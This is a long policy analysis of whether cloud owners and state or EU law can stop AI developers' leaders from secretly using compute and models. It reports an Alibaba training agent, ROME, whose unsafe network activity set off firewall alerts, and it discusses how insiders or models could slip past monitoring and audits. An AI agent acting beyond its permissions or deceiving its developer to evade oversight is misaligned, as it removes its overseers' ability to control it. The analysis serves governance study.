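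Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which monitors network traffic, flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, and the team met urgently early one morning. The researchers first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's actions and found they matched.

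The researchers do not report how long the agent had been active before the first alert, how many GPUs it used, or how long the investigation took. They could change or stop the training. They say they responded by sorting the agent's unsafe behaviors into categories and creating training data and tests intended to prevent them. All of this is Alibaba's own account, though the company had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure.

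Alibaba's cloud arm did part of an outside owner's job here. Its security system was separate enough from the research team's tools to catch something the team had missed. Because Alibaba owned both, the researchers could examine the agent's records without a dispute over confidentiality. A foreign cloud company might have seen the same traffic, but it would have needed Alibaba's help to find the cause.

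The firewall responded to network activity, however, not to GPU use. The researchers said their first sign of trouble did not come from the training results. If the agent had used the same chips for a task that sent nothing suspicious over the network, the researchers might have taken much longer to notice.

### Would the same controls catch an executive?

An executive at either company would have advantages over Tian or the ROME agent. Tian left login records on a machine he had no obvious reason to use, but an executive could order a team to run the project under the team's own accounts. The records would then show authorized employees doing assigned work. As at Google, an executive could also take chips openly, without interfering with anyone else's training.

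The firewall would be little help against a project that stayed on the company's own network. Security staff who did get an alert would be in the same position as Google staff investigating Pichai, unless they reported to someone independent of the executive. At ByteDance they might have to question Zhang, whereas the Alibaba team only had to investigate a piece of software.

An insider can also mislead investigators about where to look. Tian's former colleagues say he did this just by attending their meetings. A chief executive could go further by choosing who leads the investigation, limiting which records investigators see, or declaring the matter closed.

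Leaks may give better warning than technical controls. Unnamed people told Bloomberg about Zhang's video project and the Financial Times about ByteDance's largest model before either was released. Large projects at ByteDance evidently involve enough people that some of them talk. But those sources described ordinary commercial products, and employees who spoke to foreign reporters about a politically sensitive project could face much greater risks. A small team might also know that it was running a model for Zhang but not why.

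## Does relying on cloud companies only move the risk to them?

The leaders of an outside compute owner could also misuse its compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to leading labs and also build their own AI models. A lab that rents from them may gain a check on its own leaders, but it also gives a competitor some power over its work.

### Who owns compute and who uses it

Five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier figures were lower, at about two-thirds and 60 percent, so the level is uncertain by a few points, but both versions show a rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's share at roughly 25 percent and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent.

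The figures leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI notes that the two companies make far fewer such chips than Google or Amazon. They also leave out smuggled chips, and they end in 2025, before SpaceX began renting out compute on a large scale.

A bigger limit is that the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

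| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

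Together the five labs used about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five labs' share is 38 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second, so they probably used less than half. Smaller developers, open-weight models and systems that choose posts and advertisements probably account for much of the rest.

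Google DeepMind used about a third of the compute that Google owned. The remaining 3.4 million H100-equivalents were nearly twice what OpenAI used. The leaders of a cloud company can therefore control far more compute than any lab uses, including their own.

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with 20 percent and grow a third faster than the total each year. Within five years they would have about 80 percent. If a supplier then cut off one of the labs, the lab would find few spare machines elsewhere, and the supplier would find few other customers as large.

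### The case that the risk only moves

*Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) traces how Amazon, Microsoft and Google built their AI cloud services from 2017 to 2021, using archived product pages, company blogs and press releases. They sell computing power, tools for building models on it, and finished AI services. A customer that builds its software around one company's tools finds it hard to leave, so the cloud company can set the terms on which others develop AI.

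Luitse acknowledged that such documents do not reveal the contracts' terms. The study is also about commercial power, not a leader secretly using a model to gain political power. But the two are connected, because a lab that can't leave its cloud company has little leverage if that company's leaders abuse their position.

There are also few owners, and some answer to very few people. Two founders hold most of the votes at Google, and Musk runs SpaceX. Both companies have labs that compete with their tenants, so their leaders could give the in-house lab the best machines when chips are scarce. They could also threaten to cut off a tenant that refused them something.

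Cloud companies sometimes control copies of the models as well as the chips. A business can use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. According to Epoch AI, counting the machines on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25 percent, but OpenAI has no operational control over them. If a Microsoft executive wanted to use one of these models secretly, the model, the chips and the usage records would all be inside Microsoft. On those machines, Microsoft is in nearly the same position as a developer that owns its own compute.

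### What a second company adds

The reply to this argument is that a second company makes misuse harder to arrange. If the leaders of a renting lab want to misuse a model on a large scale, the compute owner must either help them or fail to notice. If the owner's leaders want to misuse the lab's model, they must get access to it, either with the lab's help or without its knowledge. At an integrated developer, the same executives direct the people who build the model and the people who run the machines, so they don't need another company to help or fail to notice.

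A simple calculation shows when the second company reduces the risk. Suppose that the leaders of every company are equally likely to attempt misuse, with probability *p*, and that they succeed unless another company stops them. Let *s* be the chance that an outside owner stops the lab's leaders. Let *c* be the chance that an owner's leaders can use the lab's model without the lab stopping them, and *n* the number of owners. If all the chances are small, the risk of misuse is roughly

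integrated developer: *p*

renting developer: *p* × (1 − *s*) + *n* × *p* × *c*

Renting is therefore safer if *s* is greater than *n* × *c*. Suppose *s* is 20 percent and *c* is 5 percent. If the lab has two owners, *n* × *c* is 10 percent and renting is safer, but with seven owners it rises to 35 percent and renting is riskier. These percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

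Seven is a realistic number of cloud suppliers for Anthropic. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the company lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda in its S-1, the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as a seventh.

The calculation overstates the risk that renting adds when the compute owner has a strong model of its own. Google's leaders could misuse Gemini even if Anthropic had never rented chips from Google. Access to Claude makes them more dangerous only if Claude can do something that Gemini can't. The added risk is greater when the owner has no strong model, because its leaders would gain an ability they lacked.

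### How secrecy and shared investments weaken the reply

A lab's leaders would usually find it easier to keep a compute owner ignorant than to win its help, since the owner can't normally see the lab's code. Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. The software is meant to reduce costs and avoid dependence on one supplier, but it means each owner sees only part of what Anthropic does.

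An outside compute owner may be more useful late in an attempt to seize power than early on, provided the misuse becomes visible before it is too late to stop. Suppose a lab's chief executive openly defied a court, or was publicly known to have used a model to attack a government agency. A cloud company would no longer have to guess from power readings what its customer was doing, and a judge could order it to shut off the machines. If the lab owned its compute, the judge would have to rely on the same chief executive to carry out that order.

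Shared investments make an owner less willing to act on what it knows. Amazon and Google will receive non-voting Anthropic shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. They can't use these shares to help remove Anthropic's leaders, but they lose money if the company's value falls. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. If one of these suppliers cut Anthropic off, the two companies would probably go to court over whether Anthropic still had to pay.

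An investor would still want to stop a leader who was taking the company's wealth for himself, but would have less reason to stop one whose project might help the company dominate its industry, because the investor would share the profit. Heim and colleagues' warning about owners and developers colluding on false reports applies most directly to the second case.

Even then, active cooperation between two companies carries risks that secrecy within one company doesn't. Executives at both would have to trust each other, and engineers at either might notice something. Either company could also expose the other in return for leniency from prosecutors, as members of price-fixing cartels sometimes do.

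### A concentration index and a count of companies

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with many tiny companies scores close to zero.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google, 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.3 million for Meta and 1 million for Oracle. Out of 20 million, these give

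25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,245

The remaining 28.5 percent adds less than 140 points if no other company owns more than Oracle. The index is therefore between about 1,245 and 1,385. The 2023 US merger guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, so by that standard compute ownership is only moderately concentrated.

The index is a poor measure of whether outside owners can check AI developers, and it can even show less concentration when that check is lost. Suppose OpenAI rented all its compute from Microsoft and then bought those machines. (In fact it also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave and others.) OpenAI would own 8.7 percent of the world's compute, and Microsoft's share would fall from 17.5 to 8.8 percent. The index would drop by about 153 points, because two medium-sized owners would replace one large one. But OpenAI would now be an integrated developer,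 and no outside company could switch off its machines.

Counting the separate companies that could stop a particular run is more informative. The table gives this count for the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run described earlier, which needs 60,000 H100s for 90 days.

| Developer and site | Companies that could interrupt the run | Could the developer restart it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Amazon's Indiana campus | two: Anthropic and Amazon | yes, unless its other suppliers also refused |
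| Google, on machines rented from SpaceX | two: Google and SpaceX | yes, on its own machines |
| Google, on its own machines | one: Google | it would not need to |
| Meta, on its own machines | one: Meta | it would not need to |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Amazon had shut Anthropic out of the campus, Anthropic would have had about 690,000 left, more than 11 times what the run needs. Amazon could have interrupted the run, but Anthropic could have restarted it elsewhere.

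Each new supplier is another company that might notice misuse or receive a warning, but it also gives the lab somewhere to move its work if another supplier cuts it off. A cutoff by Amazon would at least alert the other suppliers, especially if Amazon explained it publicly, and the lab would lose time while it moved. Google and Meta own their compute, so no outside supplier's cutoff would interrupt their work and attract attention.

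Companies clearly differ in how willing they are to act, which the count also leaves out. SpaceX's lease of a data center to Anthropic shows how much depends on the owner's motives.

### The changing terms of the Colossus 1 lease

SpaceX gave up little when it agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Communication delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Musk said he had already moved training of his own models to Colossus II. An analyst quoted by Axios thought Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, had never gained enough users to use the older site's full capacity.

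The two companies have described the length of the arrangement in different ways. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that, according to SpaceX's May 20 filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Eight days later, Musk wrote on X that it was a 180-day lease. The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* noted that the filing had not mentioned a six-month term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) later compared the two companies' filings.

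| Account | Guaranteed period | Earliest end if either company wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public filing, May 20 | none mentioned | 90 days after notice |
| Musk on X, May 28 | 180 days, then 90 days' notice | about the end of January 2027 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 12 | three months, then 90 days' notice | early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's S-1, October 26 | until January and March 2027 under separate agreements, then 90 days' notice | early April and late May 2027 |

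Musk's account and the June prospectus may describe the same terms. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting the notice period as part of the lease. But his post says the notice comes "thereafter", which would make the minimum about 270 days.

The October terms differ from the earlier ones because the companies amended their agreements after June. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about two and a half times the earlier monthly fee.

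The difference between a six-month and a three-year lease was worth billions of dollars to investors, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The difference matters less for stopping misuse, because Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for Anthropic to complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in 18 days, or five such runs in the 90-day notice period alone.

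### Does the contract let Musk take the compute back?

Musk claimed in a May post on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but nobody outside the two companies can confirm that their contract gives SpaceX this right. Willison (2026) quoted the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, and Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it was unclear whether the contract contains such a right. The passages Cape Fear Advisors quotes from both companies' filings describe the notice period but no clause about harm.

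The public can't read the contract because SpaceX did not file it. In May, the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing it. SpaceX replied that these were ordinary business agreements on which it did not substantially depend. It said it could easily find other customers for the machines, and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences."

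If SpaceX described the notice clause correctly, Musk can end the agreements for any reason or none once the guaranteed periods are over, without proving any harm. A separate right to reclaim the compute would matter mainly because it could let him act sooner. Unless he has that right or Anthropic breaches its contract, SpaceX has to keep supplying the machines until at least April 2027.

Anthropic could probably survive losing access to Colossus. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. If that cost has grown in proportion to the monthly fee, it is now about $7 billion to $12 billion, less than a tenth of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. Finding replacement chips might be harder than paying for them, because Colossus 1 alone equals about a quarter of all the compute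 Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

### A rival as the judge of harm

Musk is independent of Anthropic's leaders in that he doesn't report to them, but he isn't impartial. He runs a competing lab, and his business interests could push him toward either kind of mistake.

Musk might find harm where there is little. If SpaceX needed more chips to train Grok, or if Anthropic were winning SpaceX's customers, an accusation of harm would give him a respectable reason to take the machines back. He has already said he might do so for an ordinary commercial reason. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that he wrote, "If compute gets super tight I said we might need it back," while promising Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp."

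He might also overlook real harm, since Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer. There is some evidence for this. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. SpaceX kept renting to Anthropic, and by October the two had agreed to a much larger deal, though a reasonable person could decide that the intrusions did not harm humanity.

Musk's way of assessing Anthropic was also poorly suited to catching misuse by its leaders. In February he called the company "evil". In May he said that he had spent a lot of time with senior members of its team, was impressed, and was then comfortable leasing them Colossus 1. Meeting those people would probably not have revealed anything they might have been hiding. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and said the uncertainty was mostly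 about Musk, who "can change his mind."

Musk's stated test is also vague, and it covers what Anthropic's AI does rather than what the company's leaders do with it. If Anthropic's chief executive quietly used a model to gain influence over a government, Musk could call that either harmful or ordinary lobbying. A contract that named a neutral arbitrator and defined the forbidden uses would give SpaceX less freedom to act on its own interests. It would also make it harder for Anthropic's leaders to dismiss an accusation as a rival's attack.

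The lease partly supports both views. Musk gained power over a competitor, as the critics of cloud companies would expect. To run Claude at Colossus, Anthropic also has to load it onto machines that a rival controls, so it relies on encryption and SpaceX's good conduct to prevent copying. But SpaceX can't order Anthropic's staff to help it misuse Claude, whereas Musk can give such an order to both the researchers and the data center engineers at his own lab.

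### Google as Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor

Google's relationship with Anthropic is more complicated because Google, like Amazon, is its supplier, investor, distributor and competitor. Google's and Amazon's clouds accounted for 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

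| Google's role | What Google would lose or gain by cutting Anthropic off | Likely effect on its willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | could lose contracts worth up to $114.5 billion through 2033 | less willing |
| Investor | its Anthropic shares would fall in value | less willing |
| Seller of Claude | would lose fees and perhaps some cloud customers | less willing |
| Competitor | Gemini might win some of Claude's users | more willing |

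Three of the four roles give Google a reason to leave Anthropic alone. Google also has more to lose than SpaceX from making a false accusation, because other cloud customers might leave if they thought Google would cut off a competitor on a pretext. Google is therefore less likely than SpaceX to suddenly abuse its power over Anthropic, and less likely to act on an early or uncertain warning of misuse.

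Google could also use its position in less visible ways. For example, it could slow Anthropic down by delivering new chips late, without accusing anyone of misuse. Anthropic warned investors that its dependence on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute," Reuters reported. The cloud companies learn about Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and that knowledge could influence how much compute they offer it and how hard they try to sell its models. Companies list many unlikely dangers in warnings to investors, so this warning is not evidence that Google has done any of this.

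Few people above Anthropic's leaders could step in if Google did not. Seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide how to vote it, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A separate trust elects most of the board, but thezvi reads the S-1 to mean that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Controlling the vote still takes more people than at Meta, where one man can do it alone. But if four founders agreed on a misuse, Anthropic's suppliers would be among the few powerful institutions left that did not answer to them.

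Anthropic is moving toward leasing chips directly so that it depends less on suppliers that compete with it. Under the plan, called Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide the land, electricity and data center operations, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself, UA.News reported. Payments on one five-year lease total $125.2 billion before interest. The site operators could presumably cut the power, but they might have no usage records and no contractual right to stop misuse.

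The plan is a sensible defense against a rival that might withhold chips or take them back, but it weakens the outside-owner check. Anthropic could instead rent more from companies that mainly rent out chips, such as CoreWeave, which would be less drastic than forcing Google and Amazon to separate their clouds from their labs. These companies have little reason to sabotage Anthropic's models. But they are smaller than Google, so losing Anthropic as a customer could hurt them far more, and they might be very slow to confront Anthropic's leaders.

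## What does the law require of a developer's internal use of its own compute?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a company to report regularly how it uses its own computers, even if its chief executive runs a private project on them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover models used only inside a company, but these laws require reports about risk, not compute, and the developer writes the reports itself. The EU collects some information about compute, but it is unclear whether its rules apply to a model that never reaches the market. China's main AI rules do not cover models used only inside a company.

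| Rule | Does it cover models used only inside the firm? | Must the firm report its compute use? | Who checks? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | yes | no | a state office receives risk summaries | since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | only if the firm seeks an assessment | no | private assessors and auditors | SB 813 from January 2027; auditor registration from 2029 |
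| New York RAISE Act | yes | no, but the regulator may add reporting duties | an office of the state's financial regulator | from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | yes | no | a state agency, plus independent auditors from 2028 | from January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | disputed | partly; training compute only | the EU's AI Office | since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
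| EU code of practice | no further than the act | as under the act | the EU's AI Office | yes, for companies that signed |
| 2023 US executive order | yes | large training runs and clusters | the US Commerce Department | no; revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US identity checks | no | only some training by foreign customers | cloud companies, which report to the Commerce Department | no; a proposal |
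| White House accord (2026) | depends on each firm's controls | no known duty | internal staff, outside auditors and a board committee | signed, but not legally binding |

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The strictest duties apply if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so Google or Meta could not avoid those duties by moving its lab into a small subsidiary.

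A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

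These summaries are confidential. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't require the office to review the summaries. The office also receives no usage records to compare with them. If a chief executive kept a project from the company's risk staff, the staff's summary could leave it out without anyone lying.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model's risks when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Developers don't have to publish this report for a model they keep for themselves, so the public learns less about it.

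The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations leaves another gap. If Meta really can match an older model with a tenth of the compute, a leader could train a fairly capable private model that the law does not cover. But the law still covers a company's existing frontier models when an executive uses them privately.

### Would misuse by a leader count as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

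- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A leader who used a model to gain power might do none of these. If he directed a hacking campaign himself, the model would have human oversight, and if it did exactly what he wanted, it would not be evading its user's control. A campaign of persuasion or blackmail could also do great political damage without hurting 50 people. Damage to the company's share price does not count either.

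The law might apply more easily to a hidden loyalty. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident occurs if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby greatly increases catastrophic risk. If a model secretly served one executive and deceived the company's safety staff, prosecutors could argue that it had deceived its developer, because the developer is the company rather than the executive. They would still have to prove that the deception greatly increased catastrophic risk.

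SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, but the threshold is high. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. On the published facts, the intrusions by Google's and Meta's models don't seem to meet the definition, so Google could probably wait four months to confirm its models' intrusions publicly without breaking the law.

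Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to rent compute, which is more than $1 million an hour. The cost of the penalty alone would not deter Google, but the penalty might still matter because of the publicity.

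SB 53 also does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The second exception would cover Google's agreement with the defense department only if the agreement's terms conflicted with the law in this way. The federal government could then permit an internal use that California would otherwise restrict.

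### What New York adds

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same compute threshold as California's law and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must send summaries of internal risks to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office can share these summaries with other government bodies. Developers must also report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

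New York's regulator may consider additional reporting requirements that would support safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require large developers to report how much compute each internal project uses, without waiting for a new law. Developers might challenge such a rule in court, since the act mentions compute only when it defines which models it covers.

New York and Illinois will also require developers to file statements about their owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent, but a publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 percent. Page and Brin each have about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so neither would appear. Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of Meta's votes but a much smaller economic stake, so whether he appears depends on how regulators define an "interest." Securities filings already disclose all three men's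 stakes. The statements could reveal more about a private company such as ByteDance, if the laws covered its models.

### Illinois and its independent audits

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law will require large developers to get an independent audit every year, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template. Most of SB 315's definitions, including that of catastrophic risk, match California's.

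The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. The auditor examines whether the company followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, public reports and internal-risk summaries, and must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

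An auditor at Google would have to look into the "appropriate governance function" that the company's framework doesn't identify. An auditor at Meta could ask whether the director of alignment and risk has any real power to object to the chief AI officer's decisions. Each company has to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. Public criticism of a named control would be new for both companies, though an auditor can't order Zuckerberg or Pichai to change anything.

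It is less clear whether auditors could see how a company uses its compute. They are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. An auditor could argue that it needs usage records to check whether the company assessed every important internal use. The company could reply that its framework makes no promises about compute, so the records are irrelevant. It could also insist that auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes.

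The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and they have missed major frauds. A 54-day training run could also start and finish between annual audits. But an executive who expected an audit would have to hide a project from auditors with access to internal documents, which is harder than leaving it out of a summary.

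Illinois and New York can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. None of the three state laws expressly gives a regulator the power to stop a training run or shut down an internal model.

### California's auditing laws

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on auditing, CIO Dive reported. Neither appears to require Google or Meta to hire an auditor.

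SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which independent organizations assess AI models, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts certain AI audits in California to register, and registered auditors will have to avoid conflicts of interest, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor also can't seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit.

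The two laws could make mandatory audits elsewhere more reliable by creating a group of auditors with common standards. They put little pressure on a company whose leaders have something to hide, since it could choose not to volunteer for an audit.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes several well-known algorithm audits that followed journalism or public complaints. ProPublica examined a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and Twitter confirmed complaints about how its software cropped photos. In both cases, people outside the company could see the results. A model that only an executive uses has no outside users to complain, so a law would have to require the audit in advance.

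The committee also quotes a proposal by Anthropic for mandatory outside evaluation. Evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models and an unredacted version of its latest risk report. They could publish most of their concerns, including those about how the developer behaved during the review. If "most capable" included unreleased models, outsiders would have a better chance of discovering that the developer's leaders were keeping one for themselves. The quoted passages do not include a requirement to report how much compute each internal project uses.

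### The EU AI Act and models that never reach the market

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk." The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical records that include the amount of training compute. The Commission's AI Office can request those records, but the compute figures cover only training, so they don't show how many chips a company uses to run a finished model, or for whom. American state laws rely more on publication, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California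 Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out.

The EU's fines are much larger than those in the American states. They can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, the limit would be $12 billion.

Lawyers can make a good case on either side about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company builds but never sells. The case against coverage starts with the act's definitions. A "provider" of a general-purpose model is normally a company that places it on the market, and the definition of such a model excludes one used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, also says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes."

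The case for including internal use rests partly on the same recital, whose exemption applies only if the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The recital also treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which under the act includes the company's own use of the system in the EU. The act also requires providers to address risks that arise from developing a model, not only from selling it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give this one.

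An executive who used a private model to spy on opponents or manipulate voters would affect people's rights, and so would probably lose the exemption. But he could describe the work as ordinary research, and the AI Office would have to learn of the model before it could object. Location may be an even bigger obstacle, because if the machines and the people using them were all in the United States, the company could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

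The dispute matters less for a model already on sale in Europe, because the company is then a provider and must keep managing the model's risks while its own staff use it. The law is least certain for a stronger model that the company chooses not to release. Such a model would also give a leader the greatest advantage.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to protect the model against insiders as well as thieves. One of the risks they must consider is harmful manipulation, which is closer to a leader's likely methods than anything in the American definition of catastrophic risk. Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show its compliance with the act in another way. Even for Google, the code can't settle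 whether the act covers a model that never reaches the market.

### Why rules about customers miss integrated developers

The 2023 US executive order contained a rule that did apply to companies with their own data centers. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster for AI had to report its location and total capacity to the government. The initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at one site. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the threshold was roughly

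10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 100,000 H100s

The duty applied to whoever had the machines, whether the machines served customers or the owner's own lab. The order separately required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including planned runs and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect such reports every quarter. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

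Even if the order had survived, officials would have learned little from it about private use of a finished model. They would have known how large Google's biggest clusters were and which major training runs it planned, but not which employee was using the chips on a given day. Still, they would have had independent figures to compare with a company's account of its work, and state regulators now have no such figures.

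In January 2024, the government proposed another set of rules, which would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the Commerce Department when one of those customers trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These rules were also not final when Trump revoked the 2023 order. They were based partly on a January 2021 order that the revocation left in place, so the government could still revive the identity checks.

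Under the proposal, Google Cloud would have checked a foreign startup that rented a few thousand chips. It would not have had to report a much larger project that Google's own executives ran in the same building, because those executives are not customers.

The proposal would also have missed many rentals. Google and Anthropic are American companies, so SpaceX would not have had to check them as foreign customers. Extending the rule to domestic customers would cover those contracts but not SpaceX's own lab.

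Lawmakers could close the gap by placing the duty on whoever operates a large cluster, as the executive order did, and requiring a record of every large workload, no matter who ordered it. They could also treat a company's internal lab as a customer, as Heim and colleagues suggested. Either way, the company's own staff would produce the records, so an outsider would need a way to check them, such as comparing them with the site's electricity use.

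### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that Pichai and Zuckerberg signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, calls for internal control staff and outside auditors who report to an independent board committee. If their companies follow it, auditors could start work more than a year before Illinois requires them. The accord might also cover a wider range of misuse, because the auditors don't have to use the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

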